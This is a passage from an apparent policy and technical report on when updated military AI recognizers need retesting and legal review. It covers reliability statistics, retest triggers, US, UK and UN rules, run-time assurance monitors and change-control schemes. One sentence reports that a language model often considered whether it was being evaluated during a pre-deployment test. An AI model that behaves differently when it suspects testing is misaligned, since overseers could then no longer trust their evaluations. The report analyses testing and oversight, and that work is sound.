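The paradox disappears if the assessor can justify a stronger belief: that the new version is no worse with confidence c whatever the old version's true failure rate. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. As the old version's failure-free record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence that the new version meets its requirement approaches

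c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

where p is the required failure rate, g is a stricter rate that the developers aim for, and n is the number of clean trials of the new version. With no new trials, the formula reduces to c. Even a perfect and endless old record can therefore guarantee no more confidence in the new version than the assessor already had in the improvement.

For A's recognizer, suppose that p is 1 in 1,000, g is 1 in 10,000, and the authority wants 95% confidence.

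| Confidence that the update is no worse | Clean trials per update | Clean trials per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 85,020 |
| 80% | 1,731 | 45,006 |
| 90% | 830 | 21,580 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

At 90%, A needs just over a quarter of the 77,870 trials it would need with no carry-over. At 50%, A would do better to start again. At 95%, the assumption removes the need for new trials, so an authority should ask where the figure comes from.

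Retraining gives little support for assuming that the new system is at least as reliable as the old one. The clearest case of unconditional improvement is adding an independent safety monitor, an approach related to run-time assurance. Barring design errors, the new system then fails only in cases where the old one also failed. A single negative flip, meaning a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, shows that a retrained model lacks this property. Its overall failure rate may still be lower, but A needs some other reason to believe so.

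Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made similar systems less reliable. In *The Moving Target*, which compares successive generations of chat models, nearly half of the changes in trustworthiness scores were declines. Those scores are not failure rates, but they give little support for a c of 90%. A could also use its own update history. Even if 24 of its first 26 updates had proved no worse, it could be 95% sure only that the underlying share exceeds about 78%. A could instead estimate c from a paired test, but it could not then count the same trials again as new evidence.

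*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) similarly argued that, for engineered systems in general, uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data. Fortnightly updates make matters worse, because each version has at most two weeks to build a record, while the table assumes an endless one. If A is 90% sure that each update won't make the model worse, and the risks are independent, the chance that none of 26 updates makes it worse is about 6%.

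The same mathematics applies when the model stays fixed and its surroundings change, as when C moves its drones to snow. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers both retraining and seasonal changes in weather and light, again assuming that the new situation is no worse than the old. Littlewood and colleagues recall that engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. C could hardly claim that snow is no harder than farmland for a model trained on summer fields.

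Authorities can also gather evidence while a system is in service. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that operators introduce a new system on a small scale and expand its use as safe operation accumulates. B might fly each update on two drones before giving it to the other eight. With a new version every fortnight, though, the two-drone trial could take up most of the time before the next update.

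### When a trial counts for less

All these calculations treat each trial as an independent draw from the conditions of use. Encounters from one flight share the same light, weather and camera fault, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred from separate flights. Survey statisticians make a rough correction:

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of encounters per flight, and r is the correlation between results from the same flight. With 3,000 encounters from 30 flights and a correlation of 0.1, A has the equivalent of about 275 independent trials. A run with no failures then supports a failure rate of about 1.1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative Bayesian approach to trials that may be correlated, so an assessor need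 not assume independence.

Reusing one test set can also make an unacceptable system more likely to pass. If A's developers train 20 candidates, all exactly at the unacceptable limit, and submit whichever passes a test that wrongly passes such systems 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Developers who learn which cases failed can also train on them. The regression set that *RADE* recommends keeping is still useful for catching old faults, but its results gradually stop measuring performance on new cases.

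Test images can also leak into the training data. If a fifth of the 2,995 encounters have leaked and the model has memorized them, only 2,396 count, and the bound rises to 1.25 in 1,000. If nine-tenths have leaked, it rises to about 10 in 1,000. An authority can guard against this by keeping its test set secret and replacing it regularly, but if it uses a completely fresh set for each update, it again needs 77,870 new encounters a year. B's secret border pictures would be valuable because A cannot have trained on them.

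Language models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

An opponent deliberately makes conditions in service differ from those in the test. Suppose that one vehicle in 1,000 carries a new kind of netting and the recognizer misses every one. There is a 5% chance that 2,995 random encounters include no netted vehicle, and the update then passes with a perfect score. Even if the authority measured the failure rate exactly, it would find only 1 in 1,000. Once the opponent notices and puts the netting on half its tanks, the recognizer misses half of them. More random trials before the change would not have helped, because the opponent has since made netted vehicles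 far more common. The authority needs people who try to defeat the model before the opponent does, and new tests when the opponent's methods change.

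## When a changed system must be tested again

An authority that cannot repeat every test after every update has to decide in advance when to test again. A re-qualification trigger is a rule that names a change, an event or a measurement after which the authority must repeat some or all of the tests. For military explosives, a new factory or a new source of raw materials is enough to require new tests. A recognizer that country A retrains every two weeks needs a longer list of triggers, because the model, the place where it flies and the opponent's methods can each change independently.

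### Four kinds of trigger

The most familiar reason to retest, and the easiest to check for, is a change to the system's own weights, training data, code or hardware. Country B can compute a fingerprint of the file that holds the weights and compare it with the one in the configuration baseline. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if even one weight does, so a match means B has the certified weights. But a match doesn't show how snow, netting or a dirty lens will affect the system's performance, and B can't run the check on a rented model because the supplier keeps the file.

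A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because engineers often compress or convert a model to fit a smaller computer, so B's file may differ from A's even though both countries call it version 12. If any mismatch means a full retest, the authority will want to exempt changes below some limit, and developers can then stay just under it. Suppose a retest is required only when a single update enlarges the training set by more than 10%. If A adds 9% every fortnight, no retest is ever required, yet after 26 updates the training set is more than nine times its original size. Measuring growth from the last fully tested version would prevent this, since the second update brings the total to 19%. The amount of data is a poor guide anyway, since even retraining on identical data can change many answers.

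A change of use is a separate trigger for retesting. It covers a new region, mission, target or user, and a decision to let the system act on reports that people used to check. Country C's move from farmland to snow is a change of use, although its system's weights stay the same. The trigger works only if somebody declares the change and the certificate defines the approved use precisely enough to show that it has changed. A's developers could avoid this trigger for years by describing the approved use as all terrain in all weather, even if their testers had covered little of that terrain. The authority can prevent this by approving only conditions for which it has test results. Even then, the trigger does not apply when an opponent covers its trucks with new netting, because the allies are still using the drones as before.

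Operators can catch some undeclared changes by measuring performance in service or by checking whether the inputs have shifted away from the training data. Whether these checks trigger a retest depends heavily on what they measure. If ambulances make up 1% of encounters and an update makes the recognizer miss all of them, average accuracy falls by about one percentage point, so an alarm set at two points would not go off. Accuracy checks also need someone to supply the correct answers. A unit that wants to keep flying can make an alarm less likely by labeling fewer pictures, or by having analysts start from the model's own answer, which they will tend to accept. An opponent can also set off the alarm and ground the drones by putting out enough strange decoys.

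The last kind of trigger is elapsed time or an incident. An annual retest doesn't depend on measuring changes to the system or on anyone declaring them honestly. But with fortnightly updates, 25 versions can go into service between tests, and developers who know the test date can prepare an unusually careful release for it. An incident, such as an attack on the wrong vehicle, is better evidence that something is wrong, but it triggers a retest only after the harm is done, and only if someone notices and reports it. A crew rarely learns that its drone missed a tank, and a unit that expects to lose its drones after reporting a mistake has a reason not to report one.

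An authority therefore needs all four kinds, and it will get false alarms. If it watches ten independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm every fortnight, at least one will go off in about 40% of fortnights, or about ten times a year. Repeating the whole test campaign each time would be unreasonable. An alarm should lead first to a quick investigation, and the authority should decide how much to retest based only on the findings.

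### American and British rules

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, last reissued in January 2023. It calls for further verification and testing after any change to a weapon that has passed its initial operational test. Testers must run a regression test, automated where feasible, to confirm that the change hasn't degraded critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states, such as searching or tracking, and for changes in the allowed transitions between states. New states need their own tests, and changed transitions may lead to another operational test of the whole weapon.

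These rules suit hand-written software better than trained models. After A retrains its recognizer, the drone will usually have the same states and move between them as before, but it may now mistake an ambulance for an army truck. A tester who checked only the states and safety features such as the abort command could approve the update without finding any negative flips.

An autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets without further human action, generally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials as well, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some types, including certain defences against incoming attacks. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of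 defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one.

That list is better than the regression rule because it includes the surroundings and the opponent, but it sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". The directive also applies only to weapons, so it may not cover the recognizer if A's drones just take pictures and analysts decide what to do with them.

A June 2026 memorandum ordered a revision of the directive, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) called for updating the definitions and complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition affects retesting because it determines which modified weapons go back to the senior officials.

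The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed rules for operational tests. Each programme manager must write a plan for maintaining the AI in service, including the criteria that will trigger new tests. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment, and list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, and what regression testing follows. Testers must also help set up ways to detect data drift quickly and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

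The manual covers most of what is needed, but it lets the programme manager set the thresholds for retesting. Two American programmes could both follow it and retest at quite different points. An ally told only that a programme complies with the manual therefore doesn't know which updates are retested, and has to ask for the programme's criteria.

The Department of Defense tried to make the tests hard to game. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and grow over time. Testers also work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to the developer's data, weights and training methods. A would need the same access from the company that rents it a base model. But the manual does not apply to generative AI, or to reinforcement learning, in which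 a model learns by trial and reward. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. The manual therefore has no retesting rule for a language model that a headquarters uses to summarize intelligence reports, even though suppliers may replace such a model several times a year.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers is advisory, and it leaves emerging problems with generative AI to later editions. To handle rapid change, it mainly recommends bringing testers in early and having them evaluate the model continuously while developers refine it. This should shorten the wait after each update, but it also makes the test data harder to keep secret, because developers who work alongside testers for months learn what the testers look for.

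Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It covers defence AI in general, throughout a system's life, and relies on risk assessment and named senior officers who answer for the risk. Under an arrangement like this, whether an update needs new tests depends largely on how much risk officers think it adds. This is flexible and gives a small change to a dangerous system more attention than a large change to a harmless one. But officers can only judge the added risk of a retrained model after at least a brief test.

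### When an update makes a new weapon

Lawyers also have to decide when a changed weapon needs another review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't define "new". Under a 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the term covers existing weapons that a country modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons that have passed a review but have changed since.

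The guide's broader wording would require A to carry out 26 legal reviews a year, while a narrow reading of "function" might require none, because the recognizer's job is still to recognize vehicles. Neither result is sensible. A lawyer needs to know whether the new version can still tell a military truck from an ambulance, and that can change even when the recognizer's job stays the same.

One proposal is to make the legal review iterative. Legal advisers would start during design, attach conditions to their approval, and review the system again when tests or monitoring show that it no longer meets them. The Australian government has convened a series of expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons, and held the third in Geneva with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarizes that meeting.

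Suppose A's lawyers approve the recognizer on condition that it mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances for military vehicles. Most updates would then need no new legal opinion, only evidence that the condition still holds. But to show this with 95% confidence without relying on earlier tests, A would need 2,995 encounters with ambulances, all without such a mistake. If testers can't do this every fortnight, the lawyers would have to review each update again.

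It can also be hard to tell what the lawyers should review. In September 2026, a UN expert group characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that work together may vary from one attack to the next. Sensors and analysis software might therefore need an Article 36 review just because they could supply data to an autonomous weapon.

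The group's chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old. But he also stressed that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that view, B could turn A's recognizer into part of an autonomous weapon by connecting it to an armed drone, without changing the weights and possibly without A's knowledge.

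### The UN drafts and the 2023 declaration

The expert group, known as the GGE on LAWS (Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems), works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Under the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, states should review any modification that significantly changes how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

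The machine-learning clause would restrict online learning less than it seems to. The same draft recommends limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. If B's ten drones adjust their weights in flight, how each drone recognizes a tank can drift while all of these limits stay fixed. B would have kept to the mission parameters, but nobody would have tested the ten drones in their changed state.

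Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted the word "significant" removed from the clause on modifications because it invites overly permissive readings. The objection is a strong one, because a state can't know whether a retrained model behaves significantly differently until it has tested the model, so it could skip the review based on a guess. But removing the word would trigger a review after almost every retraining, since nearly all retraining has some impact on which targets a model identifies. It would be better to keep the word and require a quick comparison of the old and new versions after every update, to determine whether lawyers need to review the changes. For instance, if the new version mistook more ambulances for trucks, that result could go straight to the lawyers.

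The CCW Group of Governmental Experts kept changing the text until the last evening. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the July draft for requiring tests in realistic and variable environments, and for requiring weapons to identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. During the final session, Peru supported keeping legal reviews for substantive modifications, according to a United Nations transcript. Afterwards, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

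Turkey, a NATO member that has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the report only with a list of understandings. It said each state would conduct the legal reviews according to its own obligations, so the text created no new duty. It also said the report did not require states to share source code or training data, which B and C would like to see from A.

The review conference in November 2026 did not turn the report into law. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's 128 parties, which decide by consensus, gave the experts two more years to elaborate an instrument. The parties will decide later whether it will be binding. Belgium helped lead the states that wanted a binding protocol, while its ally the United States favored voluntary norms. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold,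 2026) describes how delegates trying to win over Russia weakened the wording overnight from "negotiate" to "elaborate". So until 2028 at the earliest, allies can't rely on this process for a common legal rule on when to review an update.

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. These governments agree that testing should cover a system's whole life, and that they should make sure, through processes such as monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded in AI that learns by itself or receives continuous updates. This is close to the regression rule in Directive 3000.09 and has the same gap, because a recognizer can become less accurate while every safety feature still works. The declaration is not binding, and it leaves the choice of tests and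 thresholds to each government.

### Five updates to one recognizer

None of these texts specifies what A should do in a particular fortnight. The table below is one possible answer, not any country's rule. It assumes that the drones' reports help commanders choose targets, so mistakes can have legal consequences.

| Update | Trigger | Tests to repeat | Legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vehicle class | Change to the article, and change of use if crews may attack the new class | Fresh encounters with the new class; regression tests on all old classes | Yes, if the new class can become a target |
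| More data for an old class | Change to the article | Regression tests on all classes; a fresh sample of the old class | Only if errors on ambulances and other protected vehicles rise |
| New camera | Change to the article | Flights with both cameras side by side | Only if errors on protected vehicles rise |
| New region | Change of use | Fresh encounters in the region | Yes, if the earlier review did not cover such conditions |
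| Supplier replaces the base model | Change to the article | Everything, as for a new model | Yes, once the test results are in |

When developers add a class of vehicle, the old classes need at least as much testing as the new one, because adding classes tends to cause negative flips among the old ones. If A trains the recognizer to identify a new armoured car, the recognizer may start labelling some trucks as armoured cars, even though it used to label them correctly.

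Adding pictures of a familiar class will usually be the most harmless of the five updates. But the new pictures change weights that the model uses for every vehicle, so a regression test limited to that class would miss breakages in others. Replaying recorded flights through both the old and new versions would catch many of these breakages, and this automation saves more effort for this update than for the other four.

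A new camera does not change the weights or their fingerprint. Replaying old recordings cannot test the new camera, because they all came from the old one. B can instead mount both cameras on one aircraft and compare the recognizer's outputs for the same vehicles. If only B has changed its camera, B can run this test without waiting for A.

When C moves its drones to a new region, nothing on board changes, so rerunning the old regression tests should reproduce the old results. Under a rule that required only regression testing, the drones would pass even if they performed poorly in the new region. Before relying on them there, C needs to test them on correctly labeled pictures from that region. It may also have to fly them for a time with people checking every report.

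If a supplier replaces the base model, A should assume that none of its old results carry over until a comparison of the two models shows otherwise. A can make that comparison only while both models are available, so its contract needs to keep both available for at least as long as its test campaign takes. If the campaign takes three weeks and the supplier gives one week's notice, A will have to choose between flying an uncertified recognizer and switching it off.

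### Different answers to the same update

Suppose A applies the American rules, B the British ones and C the Turkish ones, and all three want to use the recognizer over snow for the first time. If it is part of an autonomous weapon, A has to consider a new senior review, because Directive 3000.09 lists the operating environment among the relevant factors. B is bound by Article 36, as Britain has joined the protocol. Its lawyers could decide that the weapon isn't new and the earlier review still holds, or they could start again because the earlier review assumed farmland. C has no duty under Article 36 and would follow its other obligations. One country could therefore clear the same version for snow that another grounds, while both follow their own rules.

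A new vehicle class could divide A and B in another way. If A's drones are unarmed and its analysts choose the targets, A may treat the recognizer as an image tool that the directive does not cover, and not review it as a weapon. B has connected its copy to an armed drone, so it may have to review the recognizer under Article 36. A would then have no legal opinion to share and would never have tested the recognizer for use with a weapon.

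If the system contains a language model, the allies can differ over which tests to run even before they consider the law. A's operational testers can't use Manual 5000.101, because it excludes generative AI, but B's officers would still have to assess the risk under JSP 936. If the supplier replaces the model, B might demand a full retest, while A's programme manager, with no specific rule to follow, might accept a short check.

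The allies can manage these differences without waiting for identical laws, though such laws would remove some of them. A could tell B and C which retesting triggers and thresholds it uses and what each version was approved to do. B could then see that A had retested the trucks but not the ambulances, and run the ambulance tests itself.

### Whether retesting stops useful updates

Developers fairly object that if rules require new tests after every change, commanders may get improvements late or not at all, and an out-of-date recognizer is dangerous too. Suppose the current model misses 30% of vehicles over snow and an update would miss 10%. If it encounters 100 such vehicles a week, delaying the update three weeks for testing would mean 60 more missed vehicles.

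The complaint is right about full retests, for which A would need 77,870 clean trials a year. But a trigger can require a smaller test. Suppose two updates a year need the full 2,995 trials each, six need 599 new trials each of whatever changed, and the other eighteen need only automated replays of recorded flights. A would then have to arrange 9,584 new trials a year, about an eighth as many.

This saving leaves A without independent proof that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for the eighteen routine updates. A knows only that the new version did about as well as the old one on recorded flights, and recordings can't include a kind of netting that no drone has yet photographed. An authority could accept this for a recognizer whose reports people check, but refuse it for one that fires without a check. Some authorities will also want to approve the routine updates in advance through a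 change plan.

A can shorten the wait further by limiting where it uses a new version. If it releases the snow update only for flights over snow and keeps the old version for farmland, testers can test the update on summer fields later. Crews then have to know which version to load, and A has to maintain both. The 60 missed vehicles in the example above are a good reason to release the update early for restricted use, with people checking every report, but not to load it onto every drone that evening, because nobody yet knows how well it recognizes the trucks that the old version recognized.

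## Certifying safety limits or the update process

An authority that can't keep up with a model's updates can certify something that changes less often. It can certify a set of safety limits, with a separate device that takes over when the model is about to break them. Or it can approve the procedure that developers follow each time they make a new version. If either were enough, country A could keep retraining its recognizer every two weeks, and countries B and C would only occasionally need to examine a new certificate.

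### A monitor and a way out

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run-time assurance, in which a separately verified monitor overrides whatever is flying the aircraft, whether a person or a neural network, when the aircraft is about to leave safe limits.

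Engineers have to build a monitor, a fallback and a switching rule. The monitor tracks the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. The fallback is a simple controller that does one job reliably, such as braking or climbing. The switching rule determines when the fallback takes over, and it is hard to get right because the fallback has to start well before the aircraft reaches the limit.

For a small drone with rotors, the rule can be a line of school physics. If the drone is d metres from a boundary and can brake at a metres per second squared, it can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

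v² ≤ 2ad

At 40 metres from the limit, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, a drone's highest safe speed is 20 metres per second. A faster drone has not yet broken the limit but can no longer avoid breaking it. If the monitor and motors take half a second to react, the highest safe speed drops to 17.7 metres per second.

The formula doesn't depend on the model that steers the drone, so engineers don't need to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. But it does depend on how hard the drone can brake. Suppose B fits a heavier camera and the braking falls to 4 metres per second squared. A drone that starts to brake 40 metres from the boundary, at 20 metres per second, will now stop 10 metres past it. Allies could share one monitor design through all of A's updates, but each would have to verify it on its own aircraft.

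A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback might be a circle that it can fly safely for as long as necessary. Engineers can work out beforehand where the fallback will succeed, or they can have the onboard computer repeatedly simulate the escape and intervene when the simulated escape barely succeeds. Simulation works better for complicated aircraft, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise treats knowledge of where the fallback can recover as the main constraint on a safe rule for switching to it.

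*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly. ASTM International, a standards body, has already published recommendations for certifying run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the monitor can itself fail or come under cyberattack, and that a system doesn't need one if a simple controller could run it. They also don't regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller, since a model that triggers the fallback every few minutes may be safe but won't complete many missions.

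### The X-62A

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement to fly AI that changed between flights. Its X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified F-16 that can hand its controls to an AI agent. In December 2022, agents from two research programmes flew it in 12 flight tests. Engineers switched between algorithms in minutes, and one team could update its agents with flight data and fly them again within hours. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this caused no airworthiness or safety issues, and credited the aircraft's safety trip system.

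In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes these as the first such tests in the air. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updating it overnight for the next morning's flight.

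The 100,000 figure counts lines of code, not updates, and it is a poor measure of how much the AI's behavior changed, because retraining can alter every weight in a model without changing any code. Twenty-one flights are also too few to show that pilots would rarely need to intervene. Even if each flight had been an independent dogfight, a record with no interventions would be compatible with pilots having to intervene in up to 13% of flights. The programme does show that an authority can allow very rapid updates to an experimental aircraft when something that hasn't changed can take over. On the X-62A, that included two trained pilots, but A's drones have no pilots on board.

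Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of an automatic safety filter on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their filter doesn't switch abruptly from pilot to fallback but mixes the two:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. It rises to 1 as the aircraft reaches the last point from which the fallback, a level 180-degree turn, can still keep it safe. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and out of forbidden airspace in the others. The g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the engineers' equations assumed.

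The filter's mathematical guarantee applies to those equations, which treat the aircraft as a point and ignore the wind. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* adds that blended designs like this one are hard to certify formally. No AI flew the aircraft in these tests, but *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation of the X-62A in which a related filter overrode a neural network to avoid another aircraft.

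### Errors that no instrument can measure

Instruments can measure altitude, separation and g-force. But if A's recognizer misclassifies an ambulance as a tank, the drone's height, speed and position may all be normal. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to identify the vehicle as an ambulance. If engineers had a component that could do this reliably, they would use it as the recognizer.

Goodman and colleagues ran into this problem with their Navy prototype. They couldn't measure accuracy on live images because nobody had labeled them, so their monitor used substitutes, such as the gap between the scores of the model's top two answers and whether the most similar training images had the same label. These measures correlated with accuracy in their tests on digits. They are likely to help least when the model is confidently wrong, for example because an ambulance closely resembles the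 army trucks in its training data.

A second, frozen recognizer could catch some mistakes. If A's model labeled 5% of ambulances as military vehicles and the second model independently caught 95% of those errors, only 0.25% of ambulances would still be mislabeled. But models trained on similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes. If the second model repeated 60% of the first one's errors, 3% of ambulances would still be mislabeled. The second recognizer would also need its own extensive tests and would go out of date.

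Measurable limits can still reduce the damage. A monitor could block reports from outside the approved region or height range and stop any report from reaching a weapon until a person had checked it. These are sensible rules to certify once and keep through every update, but B can't use them to check whether version 13 recognizes ambulances as well as version 12 did.

### Approving changes in advance

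Somebody has to test the new version to answer that question, but the authority can decide in advance what the test will be and which changes it will cover. The best-developed scheme of this kind comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer significantly changes a medical device. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a plan listing future changes together with the device, so the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission.

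The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the permitted changes. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the manufacturer might list retraining on images from two more types of scanner. It couldn't use the plan to start diagnosing tumours, because the device must keep its intended use.
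- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The pass marks are fixed in advance, and an update that misses them doesn't go out under the plan.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, compares the changed device with the original, and considers what happens if the manufacturer makes all the changes.

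A military authority could require the comparison with the original after every update, to catch small losses that add up.

The FDA reviews the plan but doesn't see each update's results before release. It relies on the manufacturer to follow the protocol, keep records and report problems. A defence ministry should probably have people outside the development team run the final tests, since developers have an interest in interpreting borderline results favourably. In 2023 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed on five guiding principles for change plans, though each still approves devices for itself.

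The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but if the system continues to learn on the market, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. In principle this allows online learning. The FDA has to approve planned changes, whereas for many high-risk uses under the Act the provider carries out the assessment itself and needs no outside approval. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover A's recognizer, although EU members could copy the provision into their own military rules.

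Under UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, a national authority audits a vehicle manufacturer's system for managing software updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority also approves each type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the regulation recognize that approval. The manufacturer must track the software on its vehicles, check that each update is compatible with them, and protect updates from tampering. If an update fails partway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

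Even here, authorities must approve the product as well as the process. For every update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything an authority has already approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. Inspectors can use an identification number to look up which approved software a car should have, much as they could use a file's fingerprint for A's drones. The United States and Canada don't belong to the agreement behind the regulation, so NATO could not adopt the regulation on the basis that all its members already use it.

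A draft UN regulation on self-driving cars, which a UN working party endorsed in January 2026, follows the same pattern. Authorities would audit the manufacturer's safety management, and the manufacturer would have to present a safety case for the vehicle, test it and monitor it in service.

### Where civil aviation stands

Aviation regulators closely examine how developers build a system. Engineers traditionally draw this process as a V, with the steps from requirements to code going down one side and the tests going up the other. In 2020 EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V for machine learning, making a W. The first V covers the model's requirements, its data, its training and the checks on the result. The second covers installing the model on the aircraft's computer and testing it there.

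EASA plans to begin with soft law, such as detailed specifications, rather than binding rules, according to *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a paper by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart for a German aerospace congress in 2025. The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard details the W-shaped process, but it is still a draft, and its first issue does not cover online learning.

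Developers can still update a model that only learns offline. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) describe this as replacing one static model with another. They want evidence of performance during development, after training, and after engineers convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft. They don't say how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk, which two allies would most need to agree on.

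These civil rules don't bind air forces. In Europe each country regulates its own military aircraft, though the European Defence Agency publishes common criteria. De Cacqueray and colleagues, who work for Airbus, tried the civil process on two invented military systems. One finds the receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images, and the other identifies targets for a drone operator. The process suited both, with some difficulties. If a customer keeps its operating conditions secret, engineers can write the wrong requirements and train the system on the wrong images. They also expect military updates to come more often than civil ones, and think the draft standard may need adjusting for that.

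De Cacqueray and colleagues' target recognizer received level E, the lowest of aviation's five levels of criticality, because a wrong identification wouldn't endanger the aircraft. The scale measures only danger to the flight, so it excludes harm to people on the ground, such as those in a misidentified ambulance. They recommend the full process anyway, but a contractor who did only what level E requires could skip nearly all of it. A's authority would therefore need another scale for the harm that a misidentification can do.

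### Air Sight, a vehicle detector

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes Air Sight, a system similar to A's recognizer, built to pick out military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. The team fine-tuned YOLOv8, an existing object detector, on a public collection of military vehicle pictures and then froze it. They placed it at level D, where a failure has only minor consequences for the aircraft, although they accepted that its output could influence tactical decisions. So two teams have put similar military recognizers at different levels.

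No aviation authority certified Air Sight. The researchers scored it themselves, with automated checks and manual reviews, and gave it 74.7 out of 100, or "moderate assurance" on their scale.

| Area | Score | Weight in total |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 30% |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 20% |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% |

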